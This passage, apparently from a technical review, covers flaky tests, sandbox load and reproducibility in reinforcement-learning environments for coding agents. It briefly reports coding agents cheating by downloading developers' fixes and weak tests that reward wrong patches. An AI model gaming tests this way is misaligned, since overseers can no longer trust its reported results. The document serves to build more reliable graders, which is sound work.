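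Keeping the task unchanged would not help much, because its test would reward a useless patch 30% of the time. Someone would have to rewrite the test to force the threads into the order that triggers the bug. A network test that can never pass in an offline sandbox also needs repair, because a model cannot learn about network code from a task that always gives 0. Discarding such tasks mainly loses the training that repaired versions could have provided.

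Much of the selection also happens before any check for flakiness. Badertdinov and colleagues note that their second dataset only covers projects that fit in one container, so it has few systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue. Such systems are also likely to have tests that wait for a network or another process. Removing the 970 unstable tasks widens this gap only slightly.

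No published experiment shows how much the bias affects a trained model. Badertdinov and colleagues leave the comparison between filtered and unfiltered training for future work. Liu and colleagues found that training on filtered tasks gave better results on held-out benchmarks than training on unfiltered ones. But both sets of tasks had passed their basic execution check, and they differed in how well the tests matched the issues. A direct test would be to train one model with the asynchronous tasks repaired and another with them removed, then measure both on new bugs in network code.

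A builder can label doubtful tasks instead of discarding them, which lets each trainer decide what to exclude. Badertdinov and colleagues automatically label problems such as dependence on outside resources or on names that the issue does not mention. A trainer whose sandboxes have reliable network access could then keep tasks that someone working offline would have to remove.

### Dropping the test or the task

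In the running example, one of the 40 tests is flaky. Discarding the whole task also discards the 39 stable tests. Removing only the flaky test keeps the task and stops the false failures, but a patch that breaks the behaviour covered by that test will now earn the reward.

Which is worse depends on how often the model makes that particular mistake. Suppose a share $p$ of rollouts is correct, the test has flake rate $f$, and a share $b$ of rollouts passes everything else but breaks what this test checks. With the test in place, a share $pf$ of all rollouts is correct but rejected. Without it, a share $b$ is wrong but rewarded. Removing the test gives fewer wrong rewards if

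$$b < pf$$

If 60% of rollouts are correct and a test has a 5% flake rate, removing the test gives fewer wrong rewards as long as fewer than 3% of rollouts would break the behaviour it covers. At a flake rate of 0.1%, the limit falls to 0.06%, and keeping the test is usually better. This calculation assumes that the test always fails on broken code. It also treats the two errors as equally bad, which favours removal. Without the test, the same mistake is always rewarded, so a model can learn to make it, whereas random false failures can hit any correct patch.

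Weak tests are already a more common problem than unstable ones. Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks that had passed their basic check. In 30% of the tasks, a wrong patch earned the full reward. In one task from the image library Pillow, the issue asks for a function to invert black-and-white images, but the test only calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Removing tests to keep unstable tasks can let more wrong patches pass.

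The effect of removing a flaky test also depends on whether it is a pass-to-pass or a fail-to-pass test. The average SWE-Gym task has 761 tests, of which 10 are fail-to-pass, so losing one pass-to-pass test usually changes little. The average SWE-sweep bug has only 1.6 fail-to-pass tests, and removing one would often leave no test to show that the bug is fixed. Lieret and colleagues remove an unstable test from the project's existing suite but keep the bugs, whereas they remove a bug if one of its hidden tests is unstable. This is a sensible rule for training sets as well.

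Removing individual flaky tests can save many tasks when a project's tasks share a test suite. If 50 tasks include the same flaky pass-to-pass test, discarding unstable tasks could eliminate all 50, while removing the test takes only one check from each. Shared flaky tests may partly explain why 84 projects dropped out of SWE-rebench V2, whose builders always ran the whole suite.

How to remove a test depends on the grader. For SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE, according to Liu and colleagues, only the tests on two lists affect the reward. A builder can take a flaky test off its list and still let it run, which matters if a later test relies on something it sets up. R2E-Gym instead requires the results to match a recorded table exactly. A correct solution can lose its reward if it passes a test recorded as a failure, and removing that test means changing both the table and the comparison. Either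 way, the builder should repeat the no-edit check afterwards to confirm that the remaining tests still fail without a fix.

### What a dataset card should report

Most of the uncertainty in these figures comes from missing records. A dataset card, the document that accompanies a published dataset, could remove much of it by including:

- the number of runs with the reference patch and with no edit, and how many different machines and days they covered
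- the test order, random seeds, network access, time limit, and processor and memory limits
- the exact acceptance rule, including what happened when a run failed and a retry passed
- the number of tasks before and after every step, with separate counts for flaky tests, steady failures, tasks that need no edit, and infrastructure failures
- the number of passes and failures for each test, rather than one verdict for the task
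- the dropped tasks themselves, with their project, language and reason
- any test removed from a task that stayed in the dataset, and whether it still runs
- the date of the last check and the version of the container image

Some of this is already published. Prime Intellect has released the tasks it dropped alongside those it kept, as well as the program that runs its checks. Badertdinov and colleagues report counts from before and after their stability check, and Liu and colleagues separate failures of measurement from failures of the task. Results for each test would be the most useful addition, because others could then apply a different rule without repeating all the runs. If a card shows that one test passed 57 times out of 60, a trainer who has the compute to rerun failures may keep the task, while another may remove the test or drop the task.

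## Can the environment be made to give the same verdict every time?

An environment can usually be made to give the same verdict every time, as long as nobody changes the image, the machine or the grader. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 old evaluations of coding agents six times each, in fresh containers with fixed images and no network, and only two gave different results across runs. Another 23 gave the same result all six times but differed from the original record. A fixed environment can also be consistently wrong, for example if it rejects a correct patch because the patch needs a package that the reference patch does not use.

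### Images and packages

Builders create an image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. Following the same recipe twice can produce different images, because many recipes don't say exactly which files to fetch:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11-slim          # a tag, which can move
RUN pip install flask          # whichever version is current

FROM python@sha256:5be4...     # a digest, which cannot move
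RUN pip install flask==3.0.0
```

Maintainers can move a tag such as `python:3.11-slim` to a newer container image at any time. A digest always refers to the same files because it is a hash of the image's contents. Specifying the version of Flask, a library for building websites, doesn't fix the versions of the packages it depends on, which can still change unless the builder records them too, as SWE-rebench did.

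Small differences between builds are very common. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build images for 2,000 GitHub projects with Dockerfiles and succeeded for 1,123. Two builds in a row gave identical images for only 30 of these. Setting all timestamps to a fixed value made another 209 match, but 884 still differed. Many of the differences were in system logs or leftover caches and could hardly affect a test, while others were in compiled programs. Both builds ran on the same kind of machine, so the study does not measure how much an image changes when somebody rebuilds it elsewhere.

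*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) calls two environments functionally equivalent if they contain the same software components at the same versions. This is closer to what a stable test needs than identical images, which a grader does not require. The safest way to get functional equivalence is to build the image once, store it and refer to it by digest. Badertdinov and colleagues store images for all 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2, which take up about 26 tebibytes, or a little over 0.8 gibibytes per task. The kernel, the core of the operating system, still comes from the host machine because it is not part of the image.

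The grader also needs to read the test output reliably. Badertdinov and colleagues found that in Scala and related languages, the order and names of tests in the printed output can vary between runs, so a grader may misread a test whose result hasn't changed. They use structured report files where possible. For languages such as C++, they also rebuild the program after applying a patch. Otherwise, the tests would run the old program, and every patch would get the same wrong verdict.

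### Cutting off the network

Grading offline protects the tests from outages and changed web pages. It also prevents the agent from cheating by downloading the developers' fix. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports both this kind of cheating and several faults in the environment.

In some of Du and colleagues' tasks, the grader had to download something before it could run the tests, so a correct patch could fail because a package server was down. The team instead put everything the grader needs into the task image. Grading took a median of 3.8 seconds with the packaged tools and 2.7 seconds without them, and the team kept them only to make rewards reproducible.

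In other tasks, the project had not been fully built, so the tests could not work properly whatever the model wrote. Builds in LEGO-RL now stop at the first error and report a setup failure, which the trainer can tell apart from a reward of 0. The paper doesn't report how often either fault occurred, but it describes a training run in which a setup problem looked like a failing model. In that run, the average validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, while only 60 of 172 rollouts reached the tests.

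The team also found graders that applied the reference patch themselves, with an incidence of 2.5%, so the reward did not depend on the model's work. A no-edit check can detect this, but repeated runs with the reference patch cannot, because they always pass.

Some tests can't run offline because they install packages or contact a web service. For these, Li and colleagues built two substitutes for live network access. One is a package mirror, a private copy of the package server that keeps each package's version, hash and description as they were when the task entered the dataset. An installation command during training then gets the same files as before, even if the developers have since released a new version.

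The other substitute records web traffic while the reference patch runs, saving every HTTP request (a message to a web server) and the server's reply. During training, it looks up each request by its method (such as GET or POST), its address and a hash of its contents, and returns the saved reply. This removes slow servers, outages and changed data as causes of inconsistent verdicts.

The recording contains replies only to the requests that the reference patch made. A correct patch might request the same information from a different address, or in two requests instead of one, and then there is no saved reply. Li and colleagues treat a mismatch as a fault in the task and exclude the task, which leaves fewer tasks but avoids a wrong reward. A simpler system that returned an error to the program would fail the correct patch every time.

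### Clocks, seeds and test order

A builder can run the tests under a tool that gives the program a chosen date, such as the day of the original fix. The earlier test of a licence that expired at the start of 2026 would then pass again. The clock should start at the chosen date and keep running, because a program that waits two seconds on a stopped clock would wait forever. With a running clock, the earlier test that fails when two readings fall in different seconds can still fail.

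Setting the clock to a past date also conflicts with live network access. Secure websites identify themselves with certificates that are valid only between two dates. A program whose clock shows 2019 treats a certificate issued in 2026 as not yet valid, so the connection fails. A builder who sets the clock back should also use recorded replies or grade offline.

Random numbers are easier to control. Python reads its hash seed from the `PYTHONHASHSEED` environment variable, and a test can seed an ordinary random number generator before it starts. Fixing these seeds usually makes the verdict repeatable, but it can still be wrong.

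In the test described earlier, a language model misspelled blood type O, so the test fails a quarter of the time. If the builder fixes the seed and the reference patch happens to pass, the test will look stable however often the builder reruns it, whereas a few reruns with a changing seed would have exposed the fault. But a correct patch that draws one extra random number earlier in the run shifts the sequence, and the test gets a different blood type. Any such patch has a 25% chance of failing, and if it fails once it will fail every time.

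It is better to find these tests first by varying the seed, as Li and colleagues did in their filter, then repair or remove them, and only then hold the seed constant.

Fixing the test order has a similar weakness, because it hides the dependence between tests without removing it. If the agent adds its own tests and the grader runs the whole suite, one of the new tests may accidentally act as a polluter and bring the problem back. To prevent cheating, Du and colleagues undo all of the agent's edits to test files before grading, which also keeps the list of tests the same for every rollout.

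None of these settings prevents thread races. Li and colleagues also found a few tests that still depended on the order in which the file system lists files, and accepted them as noise.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Image pinned by digest | Changes in installed files and packages | Differences in processor, kernel, date and network |
| Dependencies packaged in the image | Failed or changed downloads during grading | Correct patches that need other packages |
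| No network | Outages and changed web pages | Tests that need a remote service, which now always fail |
| Package mirror | New and deleted package versions | Packages that the mirror does not hold |
| Recorded HTTP replies | Slow, missing or changed services | Requests that nobody recorded |
| Clock started at a fixed date | Expired dates and certificates | Short waits, races and readings in different seconds |
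| Fixed hash and random seeds | Different random draws for the same code | Patches that shift the sequence of draws |
| Fixed test order | Verdicts that change with the order | Dependence between tests, which is now hidden |

### Correct patches that a fixed environment rejects

Ding and colleagues tested whether the usual checks, with the reference patch and with no edit, are enough to validate an environment. They took patches written by language models that SWE-Bench Pro had accepted and graded them again under stricter conditions.

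The first version of SWE-Bench Pro has an option to grade without a network. This could matter for tasks in the Go language, because some of them download packages, called modules, while the tests run. The team drew 312 accepted patches from 120 tasks and ran each one three times in three settings. The first setting imitated normal network access by supplying modules from a local mirror, the second was fully offline, and the third was offline but included the modules that the patch itself needed. Before collecting the main data, the team registered its hypothesis that the offline option would reject at least 3% of accepted patches.

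It rejected none of the 281 patches that the team could evaluate. But the settings were identical for 222 of these, which were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, so only the 59 Go patches tested the hypothesis. The earlier formula for a clean record gives the 95% upper limit on the rejection rate:

$$1-0.05^{1/59} \approx 4.95\%$$

A true rate of 3% is therefore still possible, and ruling it out would take 99 patches without a rejection. The formula also assumes the patches are independent, but these 59 came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task often need the same modules. If the formula is applied to the 25 tasks instead, up to 11.3% of tasks could have a patch that the offline option rejects.

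The selection of patches adds more uncertainty because thirteen other Go patches dropped out at earlier checks. Counting all of them as rejections would raise the limit for patches to 27%. On one Go task, even the reference patch failed every offline run because it could not download its modules, so the team excluded the task.

The team then tried the 63 remaining Go tasks, with inconclusive results. Two of 146 patches each failed one offline run with the intermittent crash described earlier. The same crash also hit a reference patch that had all its modules, so the missing network may not have caused the failures.

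A different offline setup did reject correct patches. The LEGO-RL code prepares some Go tasks by downloading and caching the modules that the reference patch uses. Ding and colleagues reconstructed this cache for 11 tasks that they chose because the reference patch changes the project's list of modules. The reference patch failed offline on eight of the 11 tasks without the cache but passed on all 11 with it, so the environment would have passed the usual check.

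The team then ran 15 other accepted patches for these tasks with the cache, and six failed in all three runs. All six passed once the team added the modules those patches needed. In one task from the program Flipt, patches from three models each used a version of a small library that the reference patch did not include.

The team deliberately chose tasks where this was likely, so the 6 out of 15 doesn't estimate how often it happens. The six patches came from only three tasks, and five similar tasks in the larger samples had no rejections. The cache was also a reconstruction, although LEGO-RL's own code documents the same limitation. "Accepted" only means a patch had passed the benchmark's tests, which may be incomplete.

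Even so, these cases show that an environment that passes the reference patch may still reject other correct solutions. In training, this error would be systematic. Suppose all eight rollouts solve a task, but three use a library version that the cache lacks. Those three get an advantage of −1.29 and the other five get +0.77. This happens each time the model uses that version, so training repeatedly pushes it toward the version the reference patch uses.

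A builder can look for this problem by running several accepted patches from different models as well as the reference patch. For existing benchmarks, such patches are often public, so the check only takes computing time. A builder can also read the list of dependencies in each submitted patch and supply them before grading, as Ding and colleagues did. These dependencies must not include newer versions of the project under repair, which could contain the fix. Ding and colleagues have not yet shown that this method prevents wrong patches from passing.

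### Old evaluations on new machines and images

The 1,929 evaluations come from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and chooses which versions to develop further using their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each evaluation covers one patch that one version of the agent wrote for one task. Ding and colleagues ran each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

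Both evaluations with unstable results came from the same task in Sphinx, a documentation tool. One unstable task out of 200 is a low rate, but the check was limited to six runs and tasks from three Python projects.

The 23 steady disagreements with the archive had several causes:

| Evaluations | Task | What differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Two Sphinx tasks | The tests fetch a web page, and the reruns had no network |
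| 7 | One task from the astronomy library Astropy | The dataset's publishers had removed a test from the required list |
| 7 | One task from the web framework Django | Unknown |

The Django patches mentioned earlier passed all 42 reruns on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, with the same kind of database error as in the original record. Both machines used the same images and patches, and the team did not find out why the results differed.

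New images also changed some results. In August 2026, the publishers of SWE-bench moved the `latest` tag to new images for all 200 tasks. When Ding and colleagues tested a set of rebuilt images from October, the majority result of three runs changed for 16 evaluations, or 0.83%. Eight were Astropy patches that failed every run with the old images and passed every run with the new ones. The old images had version 7.4.0 of the testing tool pytest, and the new ones had 7.1.2. The team did not test the pytest change separately, so it could not say whether this was the cause. The other eight involved tests that were unstable or sensitive to timing.

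These changes did not affect which version of the agent ranked first. The winner had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 results would have had to change in the runner-up's favor to close the gap. But the experiment kept the agent's history fixed. In a live run, one different result early on could lead the agent to develop another version, which might change everything after it. Training is also more sensitive to changed results than a ranking with a wide margin, because it uses each result separately.

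The grader's version matters too. A newer SWE-bench grader could not read any of the archive's 6,006 test logs because they lacked the markers it needs around the test output. After the team added the markers, the newer grader gave the same verdict as the old one every time. To reproduce old rewards, a trainer should therefore record the image digest, the dataset revision, the grader version and the type of machine.

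### How environments decay

A task can also break without anyone changing it. The expired dates described earlier are one cause, and expired certificates are another. Some tests check a secure connection using a certificate the developers created. When it expires, the connection and the test fail, even offline. Setting the clock back prevents both kinds of failure.

Packages can cause problems when a test installs them during grading or when somebody rebuilds the image. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that stored images do not remove all drift, because package servers, system packages and online resources can change or disappear. They plan to rebuild their environments periodically. A rebuild can change verdicts, as the Astropy results show, so each one should produce a new version of the dataset, with the reference patch and the no-edit check run again.

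Web services can change their data while remaining online. Dietrich, Rasheed and Tahir (2022), in *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies*, describe a test in the biology library BioJava that failed even with a working network because a web service returned unexpected data. Ding and colleagues cite a similar problem in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, where changes to websites broke some of the graders.

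Decay can affect the issue text as well as the tests. Some issues link to documentation or design notes instead of explaining the details. If the linked page disappears, or the sandbox has no network, the model may lack the information it needs. The task then becomes harder or impossible, even though the tests still work.

### Repairing the tests

A builder can also change the test so that it no longer depends on chance, for example by sorting a list before comparing it. This is hard to do for thousands of tests in unfamiliar projects.

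The largest trial of automatic repair was at the transport company Uber. In *FlakyGuard*, Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025) used language models to fix flaky tests written in Go. FlakyGuard first runs a reported test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, then records which functions the program called in a failed run. A language model reads the error message, chooses which of these functions to look at and proposes a change to the test. If the changed test passes as many runs as the tool used to reproduce the failure, FlakyGuard sends it to the developers. By the formula for a clean record, 1,000 passes in a row rule out flake rates above about 0.3%.

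| Stage | Tests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as flaky | 1,115 | |
| Failure reproduced | 798 | 72% |
| Fix passed the reruns | 380 | 48% |
| Developers accepted the fix | 197 | 52% |

Developers accepted fixes for about 18% of the tests that FlakyGuard attempted. Of these, 37% involved thread timing and 33% assumed that unordered data would arrive in a particular order. FlakyGuard used OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so a current model would probably repair more.

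Giving the model the right code to read made a large difference. In a separate comparison on 295 reproducible tests, FlakyGuard produced fixes for 194, while a version that showed the model only the test produced fixes for 134. This comparison relied on reruns and spot checks, so developers may not have accepted some of the fixes.

Almost half of the fixes that passed the reruns in the main trial were not accepted. Some of the reasons would not matter for training, such as code that was hard to read or a developer who had already repaired the test by hand, but others would matter a great deal. In one example, a test checks that the program calls a certain function in the background, but the test sometimes ends before the call happens. The easy fix is to accept either one call or none. The test then never flakes, but it also passes if a patch removes the call. Developers want a fix that makes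 the test wait until the background work has finished.

If the easy fix were used in training, correct patches would no longer fail occasionally, but patches that break this behaviour would pass on every run. More reruns cannot reveal this, so a builder without developers to review each repair should at least repeat the no-edit check and run some deliberately wrong patches, like those that Liu and colleagues generated to find weak tests.

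FlakyGuard changes only the test, never the program. This suits training tasks, where the code snapshot should stay as it was. But it means the tool can't properly repair a test that flakes because of a bug in the program.

Dietrich and colleagues handle tests that need a network by changing how the testing tool reports a failure, without changing the tests themselves. Their program, saflate, detects the errors that Java creates when a connection fails. If a test fails and one of these errors occurred while it was running, saflate marks the test as skipped.

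The researchers tested saflate on six Java programs, with the network on and off. In BioJava, 298 tests failed without a network, and saflate marked all but eight of them as skipped. Across the six programs, it caught at least 97% of the tests that failed for lack of a network, and at least 98% of the tests it skipped had failed for that reason. It can also catch dependencies that a builder might overlook. For example, a program that reads XML, a common format for structured data, may go online to fetch the rules for that type of file.

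Designers of a training system would have to decide how to score a skipped test. Counting it as a failure brings back the false negative, but counting it as a pass is risky because a wrong patch can cause the same kind of error as an outage. If the model misspells a server's address, for instance, the connection fails, saflate skips the test, and the patch could earn the full reward.

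## What happens when the load of training itself makes tests fail?

A task can pass every check on a lightly loaded machine and still fail during training, when thousands of sandboxes compete for the same processors, disks and network. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and later ran 11,858 small ones at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions demand for millions of sandboxes at once, and lists keeping workloads from disturbing each other and fitting enough of them on each machine among the main bottlenecks at that scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the platform that runs these sandboxes.

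### From a busy host to a reward of zero

Suppose the 40 tests in the running example take three minutes on a quiet machine, and the trainer stops any test run after five. A correct patch can then fail as follows:

1. Many rollouts finish at about the same time, and the trainer requests a new sandbox to grade each one.
2. Several of these sandboxes land on one host, which has to download and unpack their images. Its disk fills up, so it starts deleting old images to make room.
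3. The tests have to wait for the disk and the processor. They run at half their normal speed, so the suite now needs six minutes.
4. After five minutes, the grader stops the run. By then, 33 tests have passed and seven have not reported a result.
5. The grader counts the seven missing tests as failures, and the rollout gets a reward of 0.

If the other seven rollouts in the group are correct and finish in time, this one gets an advantage of −2.65, as in the earlier example of a flaky test. But here no test has failed, and rerunning the suite on a lightly loaded machine would show nothing wrong.

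A busy host can also make a single test fail long before the time limit, for instance when the test waits a fixed time for something that now takes longer. Output can also get lost. An early version of Sandman's software could report a failed command as successful if the result message arrived in two pieces. The records do not show how often this happened.

How the trainer labels such a fault partly determines whether it becomes a wrong reward. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, an attempt that ran out of time kept its test score, which is 0 for an unfinished attempt. Yan and colleagues retry infrastructure failures and start a new rollout if the retries produce no verdict. This works for failures that the trainer recognizes, such as a sandbox that never starts, but a test that fails because the host was slow looks like any other failed test and gets a 0.

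### How often the sandbox is at fault

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, gives the clearest figures from before and after a repair. Early training runs often crashed or improved very slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it before checking a sample of rollouts. About 16% of the sample contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

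| Problem | Before the repairs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts made invalid by timeouts | 6–7% | Below 1% |
| Samples with a corrupted test result | 6–7% | Below 1% |
| All sandbox errors | About 16% | Below 2% |

The timeouts came from the load of training, which needed many large images at once. These filled the disks to about 95%, and the hosts were deleting old images almost continuously. The team changed the system to remove images early if the next training steps were unlikely to need them. Disk use fell to about 60%, and most of the timeouts disappeared.

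The corrupted results had a different cause, an ordinary programming error. Settings made when a sandbox started could override the ones a grader relied on, which effectively reversed the reward. So less than half of the 16% clearly comes from load. Some failures may not have changed a reward, but in the worst cases, one communication error left the model with empty output for about the next 40 steps.

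Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence that load can make a previously working task fail. They had selected 5,351 tasks that had passed the basic execution check but whose tests needed strengthening. When they repeated the check before changing the tests, 136 tasks failed. They then retried a sample of these with fewer sandboxes running at once, and about one in five passed.

If the sample was typical, about 27 of the 136 would have passed with less load, which is 0.5% of the 5,351 tasks. Some of the recoveries may have been luck, since a retry also gives an ordinary flaky test another chance to pass. All of these runs used the reference patch, so they do not measure how often load produced a wrong reward in training.

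The same team also found that 0.13% of training rollouts in one run and 0.14% in another ended in a sandbox error even after retries. In a third run, which tested different prompts and tools, the share was 7.7%. All three runs had the same processor and memory settings, and the logs do not show what went wrong in the third.

Sandman's failure rates varied even more. Yan and colleagues estimate that 99.7%, 97.0% and 91.2% of attempts got a working sandbox in three groups of training runs. In a fourth group of 39 runs, only 69.5% of attempts got a sandbox. But 12 of those runs had trouble with the service that approves new sandboxes, and every retry counted as another attempt. In the other 27 runs, the share was 99.7%.

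These failures mostly delayed training, because the trainer could recognize and replace the failed attempts. Grading the same patch twice is more useful for estimating how often rewards are wrong. Yan and colleagues did this in an experiment with 86 tasks they had already checked, and all 2,103 pairs of gradings in fresh sandboxes agreed. If the pairs are independent, the true disagreement rate is probably below about 0.14%, by the earlier formula for a clean record. A well-run system can therefore have very little of this noise, at least on carefully checked tasks.

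Evaluations have the same difficulties on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues.

### How much processor and memory a test needs

To measure how limited resources affect flaky tests, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the test suites of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects 300 times in each of 16 configurations. The standard configuration had four processors and 16 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. The others restricted the processor, memory, disk, network or some combination of them, often severely.

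The available resources significantly affected the failure rates of 46.5% of the flaky tests. The processor mattered most, followed by memory, while the disk and network mattered much less. Failures were more likely with less than one processor or less than 1 GiB of memory. Above a certain level, extra resources made no significant difference.

One example is a test for a Java library that runs JavaScript under strict limits:

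| Processors | Memory | Failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GiB | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 GiB | 18 |
| 0.1 | 16 GiB | 80 |

With four processors and 16 GiB of memory, the test's flake rate is about 0.7%, so ten validation runs would have only a 6% chance of producing a failure. With a tenth of a processor, the same test would fail on more than a quarter of correct patches.

The 46.5% is a share of flaky tests in projects chosen because they had some, so it does not mean that half of all training tasks depend on the processor. Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by grading the reference patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under 16 combinations of settings. The result changed with the settings for 15 tasks, 11 because network access was blocked and four because the processor was restricted. Ding and colleagues similarly found that cutting the processor share to a quarter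 changed almost no verdicts.

Other datasets are more sensitive. In SWE-Gym, Yan and colleagues found that 115 of the 2,401 tasks were condition-dependent. They also found 22 tasks from the data-analysis library modin that ran out of memory with 8 GiB but passed with 16 GiB. They cite a 2026 study from Anthropic, *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, as further evidence that resource settings can change coding evaluation results.

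Experiments with fixed limits may understate what happens on an overloaded host. A sandbox limited to a quarter of a processor always gets that quarter, and its disk and network still respond normally. On a busy host, its share of the processor can change from one second to the next, and everything else may be slow too.

### Why failures come in bursts

Sandboxes tend to start together. One of the Sandman groups averaged 1.8 sandbox requests per second, but made 132 in one second when two runs started at once. Every request passes through the same services, which approve the sandbox, choose a host and assign a network address. These services can become overloaded even when plenty of processors are free.

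Retrying failed requests can then make the overload worse. Before building Sandman, Yan and colleagues used a managed service that accepted at most 30 requests per second to stop sessions. When many sessions ended together, the trainer kept repeating refused requests, sending 8 to 13 for the same session. The total reached about 117 per second, and rollouts timed out.

Abandoned sandboxes cause a similar problem. If a trainer's request for a sandbox times out, the cluster may still create that sandbox while the trainer requests another. In one stress test, at least 4,181 sandboxes were running without a rollout to use them. They took up space that other rollouts needed, which could cause more timeouts.

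These bursts are a form of the shared noise described earlier, so it is hard to tell from an average error rate how bad the worst training steps are.

### Why slow tests and long rollouts suffer most

The closer a test suite's normal run time is to the time limit, the less a host has to slow down before the suite times out. The table shows how much slowdown it would take.

| Normal run time | Five-minute limit | Thirty-minute limit |
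|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 times slower | 60 times slower |
| 2 minutes | 2.5 times slower | 15 times slower |
| 3 minutes | 1.7 times slower | 10 times slower |
| 4 minutes | 1.25 times slower | 7.5 times slower |

Long rollouts have more opportunities to fail. If each command has an independent 0.1% chance of hitting a sandbox fault, a rollout with 20 commands has a 2% chance of at least one fault, and one with 200 commands has an 18% chance. A long rollout is also more likely to be running when an outage begins.

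One slow rollout can also delay the rest of its group. In Liu and colleagues' system, a group enters training only when all its rollouts have finished, and the trainer drops rollouts that started too many model updates ago. At one point, one of the six servers running the model had 186 requests while the others had eight each. The resulting delays caused the trainer to drop 27 rollouts per update. Distributing the groups more evenly reduced that number to 0.8.

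Large projects often have slow test suites, and difficult tasks usually need long rollouts. Overload is therefore likely to cause the most false failures on tasks where correct solutions were already rare.

### When speed is part of the task

For most repository tasks, the time limit only stops programs that hang, so a trainer can raise it without changing what counts as correct. But in a contest-style problem, the limit is part of the specification. If a program must finish within two seconds, one that takes ten should fail, because the problem requires a faster method. Raising the limit to allow for a busy host would also let slower methods pass.

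A correct program that normally takes 1.6 seconds will miss a two-second limit if a busy host increases its running time by more than 25%. Most contest tests leave more room. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* measured an average of 0.088 seconds per test on a widely used set of contest problems, and 99% of the tests took less than about half a second. Even if they ran four times slower, nearly all would still finish within two seconds. The risk is mostly in the few tests with large inputs, which are also the tests that distinguish fast methods from slow ones.

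Noise matters more when the reward depends on measured time. The same paper describes a case in which programs ran on the machines that were also coordinating the training. The researchers ranked each program's speed against a set of human solutions, then ran the unchanged program again. Its position moved by an average of 41 percentage points, so a program in the middle of the ranking could appear to be among the fastest or the slowest.

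Group-relative advantages can amplify this noise. If eight rollouts all write the same correct program, a speed reward still gives them slightly different scores by chance. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these differences, as it does with partial credit, so training favours whichever copy happened to run fastest.

The researchers moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each program from other work. That cluster's speed also drifted over time, so they rescaled the measurements to correct for it. Rescaling raised the rank correlation between stored and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order.

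They also generated tests with larger inputs, which take longer to run. A disturbance of 0.03 seconds is a third of the average original test's running time, but only about 2% of a test that takes 1.3 seconds. With the improved measurements and a ranking averaged over many tests, a program's position in the ranking changed by about three percentage points between repeated runs, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

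Finally, the researchers scored correctness separately from speed. A program that times out on a large speed test can lose credit for speed but still counts as correct if it passes the correctness tests. With the full method, 30.9% of one model's solutions were both correct and among the fastest 30%, compared with 13.7% after training for correctness alone. The method also changed the reward and the learning algorithm, so better timing explains only part of the gain.

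### Giving the tests enough room

The most direct remedy is to reserve enough processor time and memory for each sandbox. Kubernetes, the software that manages Amazon's cluster, reserves an amount called the request when it places a sandbox on a host, and caps the sandbox's use at an amount called the limit. Yan and colleagues set the two to the same value, so everything a sandbox may use is reserved for it.

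In the Sandman data, sandboxes sat idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetime while the model wrote its next step. On average, they used 10.5% of the processor time and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. However, they cost only about 2% to 4% as much as the GPUs that ran and trained the model, so the waste is small compared with the cost of a failed training run.

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach, reserving only a quarter of a processor for each sandbox but letting it use up to four. Their 252 sandboxes reserved 63 of the machine's 176 available processors but could have demanded 1,008. During a ten-minute observation, their use peaked at about 50 processors because they were rarely busy at the same time. If all had been busy at once, each would have got at most 0.7 of a processor, below the level at which Silva and colleagues found failures more likely.

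A sensible compromise is to let sandboxes share resources while the model works but guarantee resources for the final grading, which determines the reward. DeepSeek's platform has a separate class for delay-sensitive work, which could be used for grading.

Time limits should come from measured run times. Sandman's grader once stopped test runs after 300 seconds because a setting was missing, and some reference patches failed as a result. They passed again with a limit of 1,800 seconds. In another check, nine of 280 tasks got no verdict because the 120 seconds allowed for starting a sandbox included downloading its image.

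A generous time limit adds little time on average, because it only affects test runs that are slow or hang. If 2% of patches hang, raising the limit from five minutes to 30 adds an average of half a minute per rollout. A builder could time the reference patch repeatedly under load and set the limit to twice the slowest run.

In records that Yan and colleagues collected, creating a sandbox took a median of 4.1 seconds if the host already had its image and 17.4 seconds if the host had to download it. But sending every sandbox to the hosts that have its image can overload them. In one test with 1,000 sandboxes, the default placement put up to 65 on one host, and 254 failed to get a network address at the first attempt. When the team spread the sandboxes across more hosts, none failed, although many hosts had to download the image first. The team ran each placement only once, so other changes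 on the cluster may have contributed to the difference.

Trainers can also limit how quickly they request sandboxes. The limit has to be shared by all the jobs on a cluster, since several jobs can overload the cluster together even if each stays within its own limit.

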